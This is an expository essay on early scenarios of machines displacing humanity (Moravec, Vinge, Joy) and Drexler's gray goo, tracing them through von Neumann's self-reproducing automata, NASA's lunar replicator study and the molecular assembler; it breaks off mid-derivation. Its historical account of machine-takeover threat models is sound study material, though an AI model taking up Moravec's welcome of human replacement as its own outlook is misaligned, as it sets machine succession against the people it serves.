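# Early scenarios of machine takeover and self-replicating nanorobots, and the models of computation behind them

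## The scenarios and who proposed them

Between the late 1970s and 2000, a small group of American engineers, computer scientists and physicists predicted that machines would end human control over the future. Machines might displace people by doing their work better, or they might take over by force. The predictions drew on a view of living things as machines that run programs. If a cell or a brain is such a machine, engineers should in principle be able to build others that do the same work faster. Two scenarios, one about intelligence and one about chemistry, shaped most of what came later.

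The first scenario came from Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford University. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) expected machines that could replace people in any job within a few decades. They would cost less to make and maintain than human workers and do far better in space. Societies that used them would outgrow societies that refused. The machines would then take over the engineering of their successors, and development would speed up again. The scenario involves no war between people and machines. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a longer version of the essay begun in 1976 and revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) expected the ratio of people to machines to approach zero, until "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

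The second scenario requires no intelligence. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that would build objects by guiding chemical reactions to chosen positions. An assembler that builds assemblers is a replicator, meaning anything that copies itself. In a 1986 passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's survey of such devices, Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that eat anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this outcome gray goo.

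### The main texts to 2000

- 1976 to 1978: Moravec, who worked on computer vision, wrote both versions of his essay. He wanted to persuade colleagues that their computers were by Moravec's reckoning a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, and to describe what would follow once the gap closed.
- 1981: Drexler, who held a master's degree in aerospace engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), addressed fellow scientists in *Molecular Engineering* (1981). He argued that learning to design proteins would open a path to machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely.
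- 1986: Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation*, took the idea to general readers, with a foreword by the MIT artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. The same year he co-founded the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.
- 1987: The computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the first workshop on artificial life, the field that studies and tries to build lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemicals. About 160 scientists came to Los Alamos, according to Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, and about 340 came to the second meeting in February 1990.
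- 1988: Moravec, by now at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, a book-length version of his argument for a wide readership.
- 1990: The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin wrote for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where research would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, answered that a new class of organisms would probably appear, at first of human design and then evolving into something else.
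- 1992: Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a technical treatment for engineers. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, his early focus on self-replication had come from a biological model, and by this book he had moved to designs that do not need it.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, spoke at a NASA symposium on how people might survive what was coming. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave it thirty years at most before the means existed to create superhuman intelligence.
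- 1998: Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, extrapolated past trends and put the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s.
- 2000: Bill Joy, a software engineer and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a warning in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In the same month, April, Freitas released a paper on the physical limits of runaway replicators.

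Moravec welcomed the outcome. He reasoned that people die anyway and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should rejoice to see that culture become as robust as possible. The machines would carry the information in human minds and genes. For readers who did not want to be replaced, he proposed that a robot surgeon copy the brain into a computer, one clump of about a hundred neurons at a time, so that they could keep up. A column in the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted him as saying "This is the end", and by then he was talking of a "genetic takeover", in which one carrier of heredity replaces another.

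The others were less cheerful. Farmer and Belin thought artificial organisms could become either the ugliest disaster on Earth or humanity's most beautiful creation, and they wanted people to start guiding their development at once. Drexler argued for building the technology and for doing so safely. Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possibilities, but he saw no use in a ban because he thought it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Joy disagreed with him about this and asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. They disagreed mostly about whether the event would be good or bad, and few of them doubted that it could happen.

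### Forerunners before 1950

The idea was already more than a century old when Moravec took it up. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had recently read *The Origin of Species*. Butler observed that machines had developed much faster than any plant or animal. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that Butler at first expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He then raised the possibility that they might one day breed without help.

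Butler never settled on a view of machines. In 1865 he described them as extensions of the human body, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he described them as parasites that exploit the human taste for material comfort. The novel also has an answer to the objection that no machine copies itself. Plants that need bees to pollinate them still reproduce, so a whole society of machines might reproduce even though no single machine can.

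Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, came closer to a working design. In a paper for a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, he described a machine whose brain consisted of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels turned at the same time, a form of learning by association. If such machines made others like themselves, with small accidental differences, natural selection would act on them too. Hardly anyone knew of the idea because the paper did not appear in print until 1994.

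Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English and made the takeover violent. Factory robots of biochemical material rise against their makers, and the surviving humans have only the written formula for the living material to bargain with. The robots will die out without it because they cannot make more robots. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of this literature, likens the formula to the robots' DNA. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), the machines design their own offspring and humanity dies out. The same year, the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined space habitats that reproduce and compete for sunlight and asteroid material, though he expected people to stop artificial life from evolving freely outside experiments.

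Apart from Marshall's wheels, these earlier writers offered few mechanisms, and they had no way to estimate when anything would happen. The later writers had a theory of computation, which gave an exact meaning to the idea of a machine that follows or copies instructions, and several decades of figures on the growth of computing power. Drexler also proposed a molecular mechanism and could point to the living cell as a working example.

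### Programs and universal machines

A program is a finite list of instructions, each simple enough for a machine to carry out without understanding its purpose. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact. He imagined a machine that moves along a tape divided into squares, with one symbol in each square. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Different tables produce machines that do different tasks, such as adding or sorting.

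Turing then noticed that the table is a string of symbols, so a user can write it on a tape. He showed that a single machine, with one unchanging table of its own, can read that string and imitate, step by step, the machine it describes. This abstract computer, called the universal machine, can carry out any computation once it has the right program. Ordinary computers approximate it, which is why the same circuits can run a payroll and play chess.

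This matters for the takeover scenario because, if everything a brain does is computation, then some program reproduces it, and any universal machine with enough speed and memory can run that program. Moravec relied on this. His "human-equivalent" machine, a computer able to match human performance overall, could also replace its human program with one for superhuman chess, which no person can do. He recognized that this flexibility reduces computing power, and estimated that the circuits of the PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, would have had about a thousand times as much if one counted every way of rewiring them. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) extended the idea to robots that do with physical objects what personal computers do with information.

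Drexler took the ribosome, which makes proteins in the cell, as proof that molecular machines can be programmable. A ribosome moves along a strand of RNA and adds amino acids one at a time in the order the strand specifies. Drexler compared this to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of a punched paper tape. Ribosomes are programmable, but they are far from universal because they produce only chains of amino acids. An assembler that could build almost anything would have to be closer to the universal constructor of the mathematician John von Neumann, an abstract machine that builds any machine whose description it receives, including itself.

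### Exponential doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If it doubles every *T* years, a starting amount *N*₀ becomes

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

after *t* years. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. A population of replicators grows this way when every copy makes further copies at the same rate.

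Moravec wrote that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of ten every five years since the 1950s, which means that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every eighteen months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years. In 1978, ten million dollars bought a computer about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, and he thought a human-equivalent machine needed the power of a million PDP-10s. He therefore predicted that ten million dollars would buy such a machine by the start of the twenty-first century.

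As long as the doubling time of computing power stays constant, a bad estimate of the brain's computing needs changes Moravec's date surprisingly little. If the brain needs a hundred times more computing than he thought, the date slips by only ten years. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had raised his estimate a hundredfold, from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s. Growth is conditional for his self-replicating robot factories in the asteroids too. By his own account, they grow exponentially only if they reproduce faster than they wear out.

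### Idealisation

An idealisation adds something to a model that is known to be false of the real thing. This differs from omitting a detail, such as the colour of a computer's case from a circuit diagram, because the diagram is still true and the colour affects no result. Turing's tape never runs out, while every real computer has limited memory. Farmer and Belin note that von Neumann first imagined his self-reproducing machines in an environment full of spare parts, and no natural environment is like that.

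A conclusion can hold even if it rests on a false assumption. Many programs never come near the limits of a computer's memory, so assuming an endless tape makes no difference to them. To test a conclusion, we can replace the false assumption with the true value and see whether the conclusion still holds. For a replicator in a field or an ocean, removing the supply of spare parts changes the problem completely, because the machine now has to find, break down and refine everything it is made of.

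Moravec's comparison of brains and computers contains an idealisation of this kind. He treated the brain as 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, and called these "simplifying assumptions". Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but that a minority suspected single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. In that case, the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. At Moravec's rate of growth, closing even that gap would take only fifty years. But Vinge thought that with a gap that wide, designers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, and superhuman intelligence might never arrive.

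The simplified neuron alone therefore means that the forecast comes true later than predicted, and the forecast fails only if steady growth also stops. For each step of the scenarios, for both minds and molecular machines, the question is whether differences between the models and real computers or machines would make the prediction fail or only delay it.

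## Self-reproduction described as computation

Turing's universal machine can imitate any other machine, but it only writes symbols on a tape. Moravec's robot factories and Drexler's assemblers have to build working copies of themselves, and in the late 1940s John von Neumann asked what a machine needs to do that. In engineering, making a complicated machine takes a more complicated machine, and ultimately people, which suggested that no machine could copy itself. But organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and some lineages have become more complicated over time. Von Neumann wanted to find the level of complexity above which machines could do the same.

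### Von Neumann's constructor and its tape

Copying alone did not interest von Neumann much. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts an example from his lectures of crystals, which copy themselves without ever becoming more complex. The problem also becomes trivial if the parts are too advanced. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. At the other extreme, a designer who accounts for every atom has too much detail to handle. In a 1949 lecture quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann relied on common sense and chose parts "neither too large nor too small".

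He pictured the machine in a sea of such parts. It picks one up and checks whether it is the part that the instructions call for. If so, it joins the part to the others, and if not, it throws the part back. Three units do the work and a tape holds the instructions. In the notation of Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, *I*(*X*) is a tape that describes how to build some machine *X*:

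1. The constructor *A* follows the tape and builds the machine: *A* + *I*(*X*) → *A* + *I*(*X*) + *X*.
2. The copier *B* duplicates the tape without following it: *B* + *I*(*X*) → *B* + 2*I*(*X*).
3. The controller *C* runs the constructor, then the copier, then attaches one copy of the tape to *X* and releases the pair.

Now give the machine a tape that describes these three units. If *D* stands for *A* + *B* + *C*, the result is

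*D* + *I*(*D*) → {*D* + *I*(*D*)} + {*D* + *I*(*D*)}

and there are two complete machines where there was one. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, goes through what happens if a unit is missing. Without the constructor nothing new appears. Without the copier the offspring has no instructions and never does anything, and without the controller nothing coordinates the other two. There is also a condition that is easy to overlook. The constructor must be able to build everything in *D*, and Sayama calls this "by no means trivial". If the machine contains a single motor that its own arm cannot assemble, the logic is still sound and the machine still cannot reproduce.

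The machine uses its tape both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, which answers an old objection to self-reproduction. The objection is that a machine must carry the description it builds from, so the description must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on forever. *I*(*D*) avoids this regress because it describes only the three units and leaves out the tape. The copier makes the offspring's tape by duplicating the symbols without interpreting them. Programmers use the same technique to write quines, programs that print their own source code.

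Cells use their own description, DNA, in the same two ways. To make a protein, a cell transcribes a stretch of DNA into RNA, which a ribosome follows as instructions. Before it divides, the cell copies all of its DNA, regardless of what it codes for. Langton points out this parallel in an essay also titled *Artificial Life*. Von Neumann had described the scheme several years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

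The match is only approximate. As Shirt-Ediss notes, a cell takes in nutrients, grows, duplicates its contents and splits, rather than assembling a second cell beside itself from a store of parts. The parent no longer exists after the split, and its two daughters differ slightly from it and from each other. Each daughter starts out with a membrane and a working metabolism, so in nature DNA never has to produce a cell from nothing.

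A separate description also makes evolution possible. If an accident changes a symbol on the tape, the copier passes the change on and the constructor builds the altered machine in the next generation. Von Neumann barely developed this part of the theory. Freitas and Gilbreath infer that a constructor will follow any tape it receives, including one that describes something harmful to it, which is how a virus gets a cell to make more viruses. Once a constructor copies both itself and the program for copying, growth can become "explosive", and such machines would tend to drive out any that cannot reproduce.

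### The grid and the loop

Von Neumann wanted a proof, but his model of a machine floating among spare parts was too informal for one. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a simpler model, now known as a cellular automaton. It is a grid of squares, called cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. All the cells update together at each time step, and each cell's new state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours.

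In von Neumann's version, each cell has 29 possible states and four neighbours. One state is empty. Sixteen act as wires that carry pulses in one of four directions, and half of these carry special pulses that can turn an empty cell into a working one or erase a working one. Four states combine, delay and split pulses. The other eight appear only briefly while a new cell forms. Von Neumann used these states to design a computer with an expandable memory and a constructing arm, a path of wire cells that grows into empty space and sets the cells at its tip. To reproduce, the machine builds its offspring in a passive state, copies the contents of its memory into it, starts it with a pulse and withdraws the arm.

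Von Neumann began the manuscript in 1952 and left it unfinished, with errors in the design and an incomplete tape unit. After von Neumann's death, his colleague Arthur Burks corrected and completed it, and it was published under von Neumann's name as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) cite an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the whole machine.

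This universal constructor differs from Turing's universal machine in two ways that Sayama thinks the literature has often blurred. First, the constructor has to be made of the same parts it works on and obey the same rules, whereas a Turing machine can be separate from its tape and its makeup need not be specified. Second, the constructor is universal in a narrower sense, because it can build only what belongs to a given set of products. On von Neumann's grid that set is the passive patterns of cells, and in a workshop it would depend on the tools.

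In 1984 Langton showed that copying requires little of this machinery. His replicator is a loop of 86 cells on a grid where each cell can be in one of eight states. Signals travel around the loop, and at a junction each one splits into two copies, one continuing around the loop and the other moving out along a short arm. The signals in the arm make it grow and turn corners until it closes into a second loop containing the same signals. So the signals also serve as both instructions and data. As the colony spreads, the loops in the middle run out of room and stop copying, while those at the edge continue. Later researchers reduced the replicator to 12 cells and then to five.

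Pesavento (1995) notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that Langton had shown that self-reproduction need not be a special case of universal construction. Langton's loop is small because it can make only more loops, without the universal construction von Neumann wanted. The robot factories and assemblers in the takeover scenarios have to copy themselves and also make other things, so they need something much closer to von Neumann's large machine.

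### Life as organisation

In the 1930s logicians had found that the essence of a mechanical process is its procedure, which one can describe without saying what the machine is made of. Langton thought the same might be true of life. Biologists had studied only carbon-based life on Earth, and from one example they could not tell which features are essential to life and which are accidents of history. He proposed making more examples, mainly in computers, and studying "life-as-it-could-be".

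Langton thought that patterns of information inside a computer might be alive, but not the computer itself, and he rejected the idea that life "is" a computation. He also quoted von Neumann's doubt about his own approach. By taking the parts for granted, von Neumann said, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how real atoms and molecules could make up such parts. Langton answered that the discarded half is the interesting one for explaining how life on Earth arises from chemistry, but not for explaining how lifelike behaviour arises from simple interacting units. His answer is fair for biology, but most of the engineering of a replicating factory or an assembler lies in the discarded half.

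If life is a kind of organisation, it should be possible to test whether something new is alive. Farmer and Belin listed eight properties of life, none of which they thought decisive alone. Mules, for example, cannot reproduce but are obviously alive. Farmer and Belin then checked a computer virus against the list.

| Property | Computer virus in 1990 |
|---|---|
| A pattern, whatever the material | A pattern of magnetism on a disk or of electronic states |
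| Self-reproduction | Copies itself to other disks and computers |
| A stored description of itself | Stores its own code |
| Metabolism | Borrows the host computer's, as a biological virus borrows a cell's |
| Interaction with surroundings | Detects changes in the computer and responds |
| Parts that depend on each other | Erasing one or a few instructions can kill it |
| Stability under small changes | Survives electrical noise, but rarely a change to its code |
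| Ability to evolve | Mostly through the programmers who modify it |

The virus has the first six properties and possibly the last two. Farmer and Belin concluded that it was less alive than a biological organism, and that life is better seen as a matter of degree. They took viruses seriously. In the autumn of 1988 one had spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and halted computing at many universities and national laboratories.

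No general test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it copies itself. Sayama recounts a proof by the computer scientist Fred Cohen. If such a test existed, a programmer could build it into a new program that copies itself only if the test classifies it as a program that does not. The test would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist. Virus scanners can still work because they do not have to be right about every possible program.

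Farmer and Belin worried most about the two properties in doubt, stability and the ability to evolve. They admitted that ordinary computer programs are "easily broken by small changes", so a random mutation nearly always destroys one. Most self-copying patterns on grids had the same weakness, but a few were sturdier, including some of Langton's and some in VENUS, a system in which programs mutate and compete for a computer's memory. In VENUS, simple self-copying programs arose from partly random starting conditions. But none of these had evolved past a fairly low level of complexity, and Farmer and Belin said this was probably the central problem of the field.

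Their forecast treats hardware and software separately. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years. They estimated that the brain has ten billion neurons, each handling 100 bits per second, and expected computers to match it by about 2025. As with Moravec's date, even a thousandfold error would shift the estimate by only twenty years. They thought software would probably be the limiting factor, and they had no comparable trend to extrapolate for it. Artificial life "should fully emerge" by the middle of the twenty-first century if only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing, but it could take much longer if the field needed a long series of specialised discoveries.

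Farmer and Belin expected change to be very fast after that. The designers of an artificial organism, or eventually the organism itself, could deliberately rewrite its description and pass the improvement directly to the next generation, whereas biological evolution has to wait for useful accidents. Farmer and Belin compared this to the inheritance of acquired characteristics that the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed for animals, and noted that human culture already changes this way.

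### From the grid to lunar soil

Von Neumann's models contain several idealisations, three of which matter for any real machine. First, the parts come ready-made. Second, nothing goes wrong, although a single stray signal on the grid can wreck the machine, and the design relies on the building area being empty because the constructor cannot fully check it. Third, the machine needs no energy supply, since cells change state whenever the rule requires it.

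In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara in California tried to design a replicator that did not rely on these assumptions. The design was a factory that would start as a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, very roughly the mass that four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would strip-mine the soil. One section of the factory would extract chemical elements, another would cast and machine parts, and a third would assemble them. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components per year, enough for one complete copy.

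The group planned to gradually stop supplying ready-made parts. In the first phase, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate must then do the same, as a "fertility test". In the second, the robot receives extra parts and also makes other useful objects. In the third, it gets only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it must also build the machines that make the parts, and the parts of those machines. In the last, it gets only soil and ore. The group expected the third phase to be much harder than the first two, and the last to be the hardest. Von Neumann's machine, which is surrounded by ready-made parts, goes no further than the second phase.

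The engineers' term for the underlying problem is closure, meaning that a system can supply everything it consists of. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe when a list of parts closes. Suppose a design starts with *N* parts, and making each part requires on average *m* new parts that were not on the list. Those parts need further parts, and the total is

*N* × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *m*)

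as long as *m* is less than 1. At *m* = 0.5 the list doubles and at *m* = 0.9 it grows tenfold. At *m* = 1 or above it never ends, and no finite factory can copy itself. The industrial economy of the whole Earth clearly closes, because its machines make all its machines. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

The NASA report's figure for how much of itself the lunar factory could make, 90 to 96 percent, comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing that did not involve replication. The remaining 4 to 10 percent, sometimes called "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. For the lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary calculated only whether the soil contains enough of the right elements. Their design uses 18 elements, and each kilogram of factory would require 45 kilograms of soil to supply them all. A factory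 with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would require nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram. In every case they examined, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough for the first 90 percent, so they suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth.

Making chips takes a chip plant as well as silicon, so the share of finished parts a factory can make could be well below the share of elements it can obtain. A factory that makes 95 percent of itself by mass but imports its chips stops reproducing as soon as the shipments stop. It would be very productive, but people would still control it through the supply of chips.

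The other two idealisations are less serious. Supplying energy adds weight, with the canopy of solar cells accounting for 22 of the seed's 100 tons. The design was rough, and estimates of the factory's power demand run from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The group planned for breakdowns by including repair robots, stores of spare parts to bridge interruptions and a partly buried computer with some protection from radiation. Errors in copying the description are also manageable. If each bit has a chance *p* of going wrong, a description of *L* bits survives intact with probability about e^(−*pL*). For 100 billion bits to survive nine times out of ten, *p* has to be about one in a trillion, which digital equipment can achieve with error-correcting codes. Wear in tools is harder to correct than errors in bits. Von Neumann knew of the problem and lectured in 1952 on building reliable systems from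 unreliable components. He also planned a probabilistic model of self-reproduction but left no work on it.

So noise and the cost of energy make replication heavier and slower, while the supply of parts decides whether it happens at all.

The growth figures also need care, because they depend on whether the factories work together. If every factory copies itself once a year, there are 2^(*T*−1) factories after *T* working years. After ten years there would be 512, with a combined output of about 51,000 tons a year. The study also gives a ten-year figure of more than a million tons a year, which assumes that all existing factories work together on each new one. By then there would be over 12,000 factories, and they would have to finish another one about every 43 minutes. To do this, 12,000 factories scattered over the Moon would have to share a single building site without delay, which is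 at least as strong an idealisation as von Neumann's.

Engineers still discuss the idea. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) describes a lighter version, in which a 10-tonne seed grows to 100 tonnes before it starts to copy itself.

### Replicators in software

Von Neumann's idealisations are close to true inside a computer, where memory is ready-made, the host supplies the power, and the hardware suppresses nearly all noise. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer that runs within a real one. He wrote a single self-copying program by hand, let its descendants compete for memory and processor time, and added random mutations. He also designed the instruction set to make mutated programs more likely to still work, a direct response to the fragility that Farmer and Belin described. Parasites soon appeared in the form of short programs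 that had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Cotler and colleagues mention symbiosis among the other behaviours that evolved.

Tierra started from a hand-written ancestor. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead started with a population of short random programs in a deliberately minimal language, and let the programs run together and overwrite each other. Self-replicating programs emerged without any rule that rewarded copying. John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search. These results partly answer Farmer and Belin's worry about fragility, at least in languages that suit the purpose. They do not establish whether such programs can keep growing more complex.

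Cotler and colleagues point out that in all these experiments the programs only copy a description, while the virtual machine reads the instructions, allocates the memory and runs the offspring. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor is part of the laws of nature, so a program in Tierra never has to build a computer.

Cotler and colleagues also showed that a world can support a universal computer without supporting self-reproduction. They constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which small moving machines read and write on the cells, as in Turing's model. A single machine can carry out any computation. But each machine marks every cell it leaves, and any machine that meets another machine, or a cell that another one has marked, halts for good. The machines therefore cannot pass information to each other. A machine can copy text along its own stretch of the line, but it can never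 produce or recruit another machine. They proved that nothing in this world reproduces in more than a trivial sense. A stronger kind of universality, the ability to simulate every other automaton of the same dimension piece by piece, does guarantee self-reproduction.

This theorem does not rule out software that spreads, since ordinary computers copy programs all the time. It does weaken the argument about physical machines, because powerful computation does not by itself imply that a machine can build another one. Designers have to show that separately.

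### Simulation, machine and organism

In the proceedings of the first artificial life workshop, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee raised an objection more basic than the engineering problems. He distinguished a simulation, which consists of symbols that stand for something else, from a realisation, which is a physical system that performs the function itself. Adding detail to a simulation does not turn it into a realisation, just as a more detailed weather model still produces no rain. On this view, a loop on a grid only represents reproduction, and one can learn about life from it only with a theory of which features matter.

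The best reply to Pattee is that the distinction between simulating a function and performing it largely disappears when the function consists of handling information. A program that simulates digestion digests nothing, but a program that copies a file produces a second file, and the virus of 1988 occupied computers and stopped people's work. Pattee's point therefore does not lessen the danger from self-copying software, though it does weaken arguments that draw conclusions about physical factories from self-reproducing patterns on a grid.

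The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson denies that organisms are machines. He argues that a machine serves the ends of whoever built or uses it, while an organism acts to keep itself going, and its parts continually produce and maintain one another. Immanuel Kant had called organisms "natural purposes" for similar reasons. In *Is the Cell Really a Machine?* (2019), Nicholson also argues that cells lack a machine's fixed structure. Their proteins are flexible, many of their structures constantly dissolve and re-form, and random thermal motion jostles everything inside them.

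Von Neumann's scheme, however, requires a description that the system both follows and copies. It leaves open whether the parts are rigid or soft and whose purposes they serve. Cells have such a description, so one can call them machines in this limited, logical sense without denying anything Nicholson says about their chemistry. Like a virus, a replicator can also crowd out its competitors without having purposes of its own.

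His physical argument is harder to dismiss when someone uses the cell as evidence for a technology. Cells show that matter can reproduce itself from raw materials in a warm, noisy world. But they do it with soft parts that they keep replacing, and each cell inherits a working metabolism from its parent. Cells are therefore weak evidence that a rigid machine, built to a plan and started from nothing, could do the same. Drexler's comparison of ribosomes with machine tools has to account for these differences.

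## The molecular assembler and its model of chemistry

The hardest problem for the lunar factory of 1980 was making its own parts. Drexler thought that a replicator the size of a cell could avoid this problem because the parts of a molecular machine are atoms, which come ready-made (Drexler, 2006, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of his 1986 book with papers and letters added). Atoms of the same kind are also identical, so nobody has to machine them to size. He still had to show that a machine could put atoms together. He argued this first from the example of the cell and later from calculations about stiffness, heat and speed.

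### From proteins to harder materials

In 1981 engineers made small devices by shrinking large ones, and they handled atoms only in bulk. Drexler proposed to work upwards from molecules, starting with the machinery in cells. A table in *Molecular Engineering* matches the parts of ordinary machines with molecules that do the same job. Collagen fibres serve as cables, and the motor that turns a bacterium's tail can drive a shaft. A single chemical bond can act as a bearing if the groups at its ends turn freely. Genes serve as the control tape. Drexler argued that since these components exist, people could build machines from them.

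In the first stage of the plan, engineers learn to design proteins. In the second, they use proteins to build machines, including arms that hold and move other molecules. In the third, the protein machines build a second generation of machines from tougher materials such as diamond, in which strong bonds hold each atom in three dimensions. These need no water and tolerate heat, cold or a vacuum. Drexler wrote that anyone who denied the result would have to show that one of the three stages must fail.

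The first stage looked doubtful at the time because nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler answered that an engineer does not need to understand every protein. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folds predictably, 10^600 usable designs remain. This shows that good designs exist but gives no way to find them, and finding them took decades. According to Drexler, researchers could design and make a new protein within weeks by 2006. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer.

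A different objection to the third stage is that evolution should have produced diamond machinery if it were possible and useful. Drexler replied that evolution proceeds by small changes and cannot shut a cell down to replace its equipment. Cells have a system specialised for making proteins, so they keep making proteins, much as no animal has copper wires for nerves. This answers the objection well, but it is not evidence that the third stage would work. Drexler himself notes that no cell makes diamond fibre, so the comparison with cells does not extend to the assembler proper.

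The 1981 paper openly argued by analogy. *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced much of the analogy with calculation and gave figures for what the technology should achieve. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, lists some of them: placing reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, performing more than a million operations per second in each device, and making a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about three hours).

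### One working cycle

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the assembler to an industrial robot. In Drexler's 1986 sketch, it is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. It contains about a million atoms, enough for up to ten thousand moving parts. Together with the details he added in 1990, the sketch gives a cycle with four steps:

1. Intake. Molecules in the surrounding liquid drift until they stick to binding sites that fit only one kind, as they do in an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. Other machinery then attaches each molecule to a tool, makes it reactive and puts the loaded tool on a conveyor.
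2. Positioning. The arm takes the tool by a standard handle and moves it to the chosen spot on the workpiece.
3. Reaction. The arm presses the reactive end against the spot and a bond forms. A typical operation might add three atoms and remove one.
4. Release. The arm pulls back. The new group stays on the workpiece and the empty tool goes back for reloading.

Whether the tool releases the group depends on how much stronger the group's bond to the workpiece is than its bond to the tool. If the difference in energy is Δ*E* and the atoms have time to settle, the odds that the group stays on the tool are about e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a difference of one electronvolt, somewhat over a quarter of the strength of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond, makes the odds about 2 in 10^17. With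 a tenth of that difference, the group would stay on the tool about one time in fifty, so each tool has to suit its task.

The arm follows instructions on a tape, a polymer with bumps along it. A reading mechanism turns the pattern of bumps into movements and changes of tool. This would be enough to make a fixed product, but Drexler expected a flexible assembler to have a small computer as well, probably a mechanical one with sliding rods. The computer would add about 100 million atoms, a hundred times as many as the arm has. He illustrates its job with a rocket engine that grows in a vat, with a "seed" at the bottom that contains the plans. As each assembler attaches, the seed's computer sends the assembler's computer its position in the structure and instructions for what to do there, including when to catch more assemblers and when to let go of its neighbours.

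The computer controls the arm's movements and their order. Whether a bond then forms depends on the electrons of the molecules in contact, which no program controls. A universal computer can specify any sequence of movements, but only some sequences lead to a stable object. The analogy between assembling atoms and processing bits is weakest here, because a computer's memory can hold any pattern of bits.

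Because the assembler will make mistakes, Drexler proposed inspecting its work as it proceeds. If the arm makes an error with probability *p* and the inspection misses it with probability *q*, errors survive at a rate of roughly *p* × *q*. Some cells copy DNA this way, with about one error per hundred billion letters.

### Heat and the stiffness of the arm

At room temperature every molecule shakes, including the ones in the arm. To estimate how much the tip moves, treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness *k*ₛ is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance, in newtons per metre. Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT* in each direction, and setting this equal to ½*k*ₛσ² gives the typical spread σ of the tip's position:

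σ = √(*kT* / *k*ₛ)

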